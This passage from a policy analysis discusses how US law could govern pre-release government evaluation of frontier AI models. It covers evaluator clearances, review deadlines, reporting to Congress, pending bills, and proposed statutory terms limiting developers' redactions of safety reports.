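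**Independent evaluators with clearances.** Khan notes that the United States has only about five leading developers, so a government evaluator could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But few people have both the technical skill and a clearance. The government also decides who keeps a clearance, and courts rarely review those decisions. A law could at least require the government to tell Congress if it withdraws an evaluator's clearance during a review.

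**Statistics and summaries.** De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. The published counts of telephone records show that even an intelligence programme can produce such figures. But with so few developers, a table showing one restricted model might reveal which model it was, so officials may need to delay some numbers. A written summary gives readers more information, but the evaluator should write it, because the agency that ran the review could leave out its own mistakes.

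De Mooy wants a developer to receive written reasons for a restriction, with only narrow redactions, and a right to appeal to another authority. An appeal takes time and may reveal something about the government's methods. The law can keep the restriction in force during the appeal so that a developer cannot release a dangerous model simply by appealing.

#### When the deadline passes

A 30-day review is of little use unless the law specifies what happens when the 30 days end. De Mooy favours allowing the model's release at that point. If officials still want to block the release, they should have to name a legal power and give their reasons. This protects the developer from an endless review.

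In June 2026 OpenAI made a similar choice in its blueprint for a federal law. The law would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. Khan objects that such a rule is only as strong as the evaluator's staffing. If three companies submitted models in the same month, the federal testing centre, with its small budget, might finish one review and miss the deadline for the other two.

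Anthropic proposed the opposite that month, a system like aircraft certification in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This is safer if the evaluator is competent, but an official who fears blame could delay a harmless model for months. A workable rule would allow release after 30 days unless a named official signs one extension, with written reasons and a copy to Congress. Any longer restriction would need a separate legal power and a right of appeal.

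Agencies miss reporting deadlines too. De Mooy suggests that a missed report should trigger a notice to an inspector general or Congress, and that repeated failures should make the programme expire unless Congress renews it. Expiry is a serious threat to an agency, but it would also end the testing, and ending the testing may benefit developers more than the public.

#### Bills in Congress

Several federal proposals contain parts of this design. The AI Incident Reporting Act, as De Mooy describes it, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious AI incident. She also says the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, combined independent audits with security testing. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which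 would require evaluation before some systems are used. That bill mainly concerns discrimination, so it would do little to test whether a model can hack.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Members would have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then, which would give drafters a chance to add the missing terms.

### Redrafting a weak exemption

OpenAI's blueprint would have developers publish reports on their models "with appropriate redactions to protect security, trade secrets, and proprietary information". Khan objects that developers would decide what to redact from their own reports, under categories broad enough to cover almost anything. The blueprint's yearly audit would not fix this, because it would check whether developers followed their own safety plans, not whether their reports were complete. She recommends specifying what the reports must contain, filing unredacted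 copies with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions.

A narrower version could read:

1. This section does not excuse a developer from any evaluation that this Act requires.
2. Before releasing a model, the developer must give the federal testing centre the complete report. Staff with the necessary clearances must be able to read any classified part.
3. The developer may withhold a passage from the public only if it contains an unrepaired flaw, a method that would materially help someone cause serious harm, a trade secret, or information that a named federal official has classified. A confidentiality term in a contract is not a sufficient reason.
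4. The developer may not withhold the types of risk it tested, whether the model crossed a danger threshold, or what it did in response. If a federal official has classified one of these facts, the official must publish a notice that a classification exists and review it every six months.
5. The developer must give the reason for each gap. Permission to withhold a passage ends after one year, or when someone repairs the flaw, unless the centre renews it in writing.
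6. Anyone may ask the centre to review a gap. If the centre does not decide within 60 days, the requester may ask a federal judge to read the passage in private and decide.
7. Each year the centre must publish the number of passages withheld, the reasons given and the number of decisions it reversed.

Under these terms, the developer whose model broke into a copy of a power company's network could keep the two software flaws secret until someone repaired them, but it would have to publish that the model had crossed its danger threshold. If an agency had classified that fact, readers would know that an official had decided to classify it and must reconsider the decision in six months.

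If the centre misses a deadline, the passage goes to a judge instead of being published automatically, because a staff shortage could otherwise lead to the release of an attack method. Requesters with a good case have to wait longer as a result. The trade secret ground is still broad, and some companies will use it heavily, but they cannot use it to hide the facts listed in the fourth clause.

The biggest drawback is the security required, since the centre would hold complete reports on the most capable American models. It would need secure storage and more staff with clearances before the law took effect. Alternatively, its staff could read the reports on the developer's premises, as Illinois's auditors may have to.
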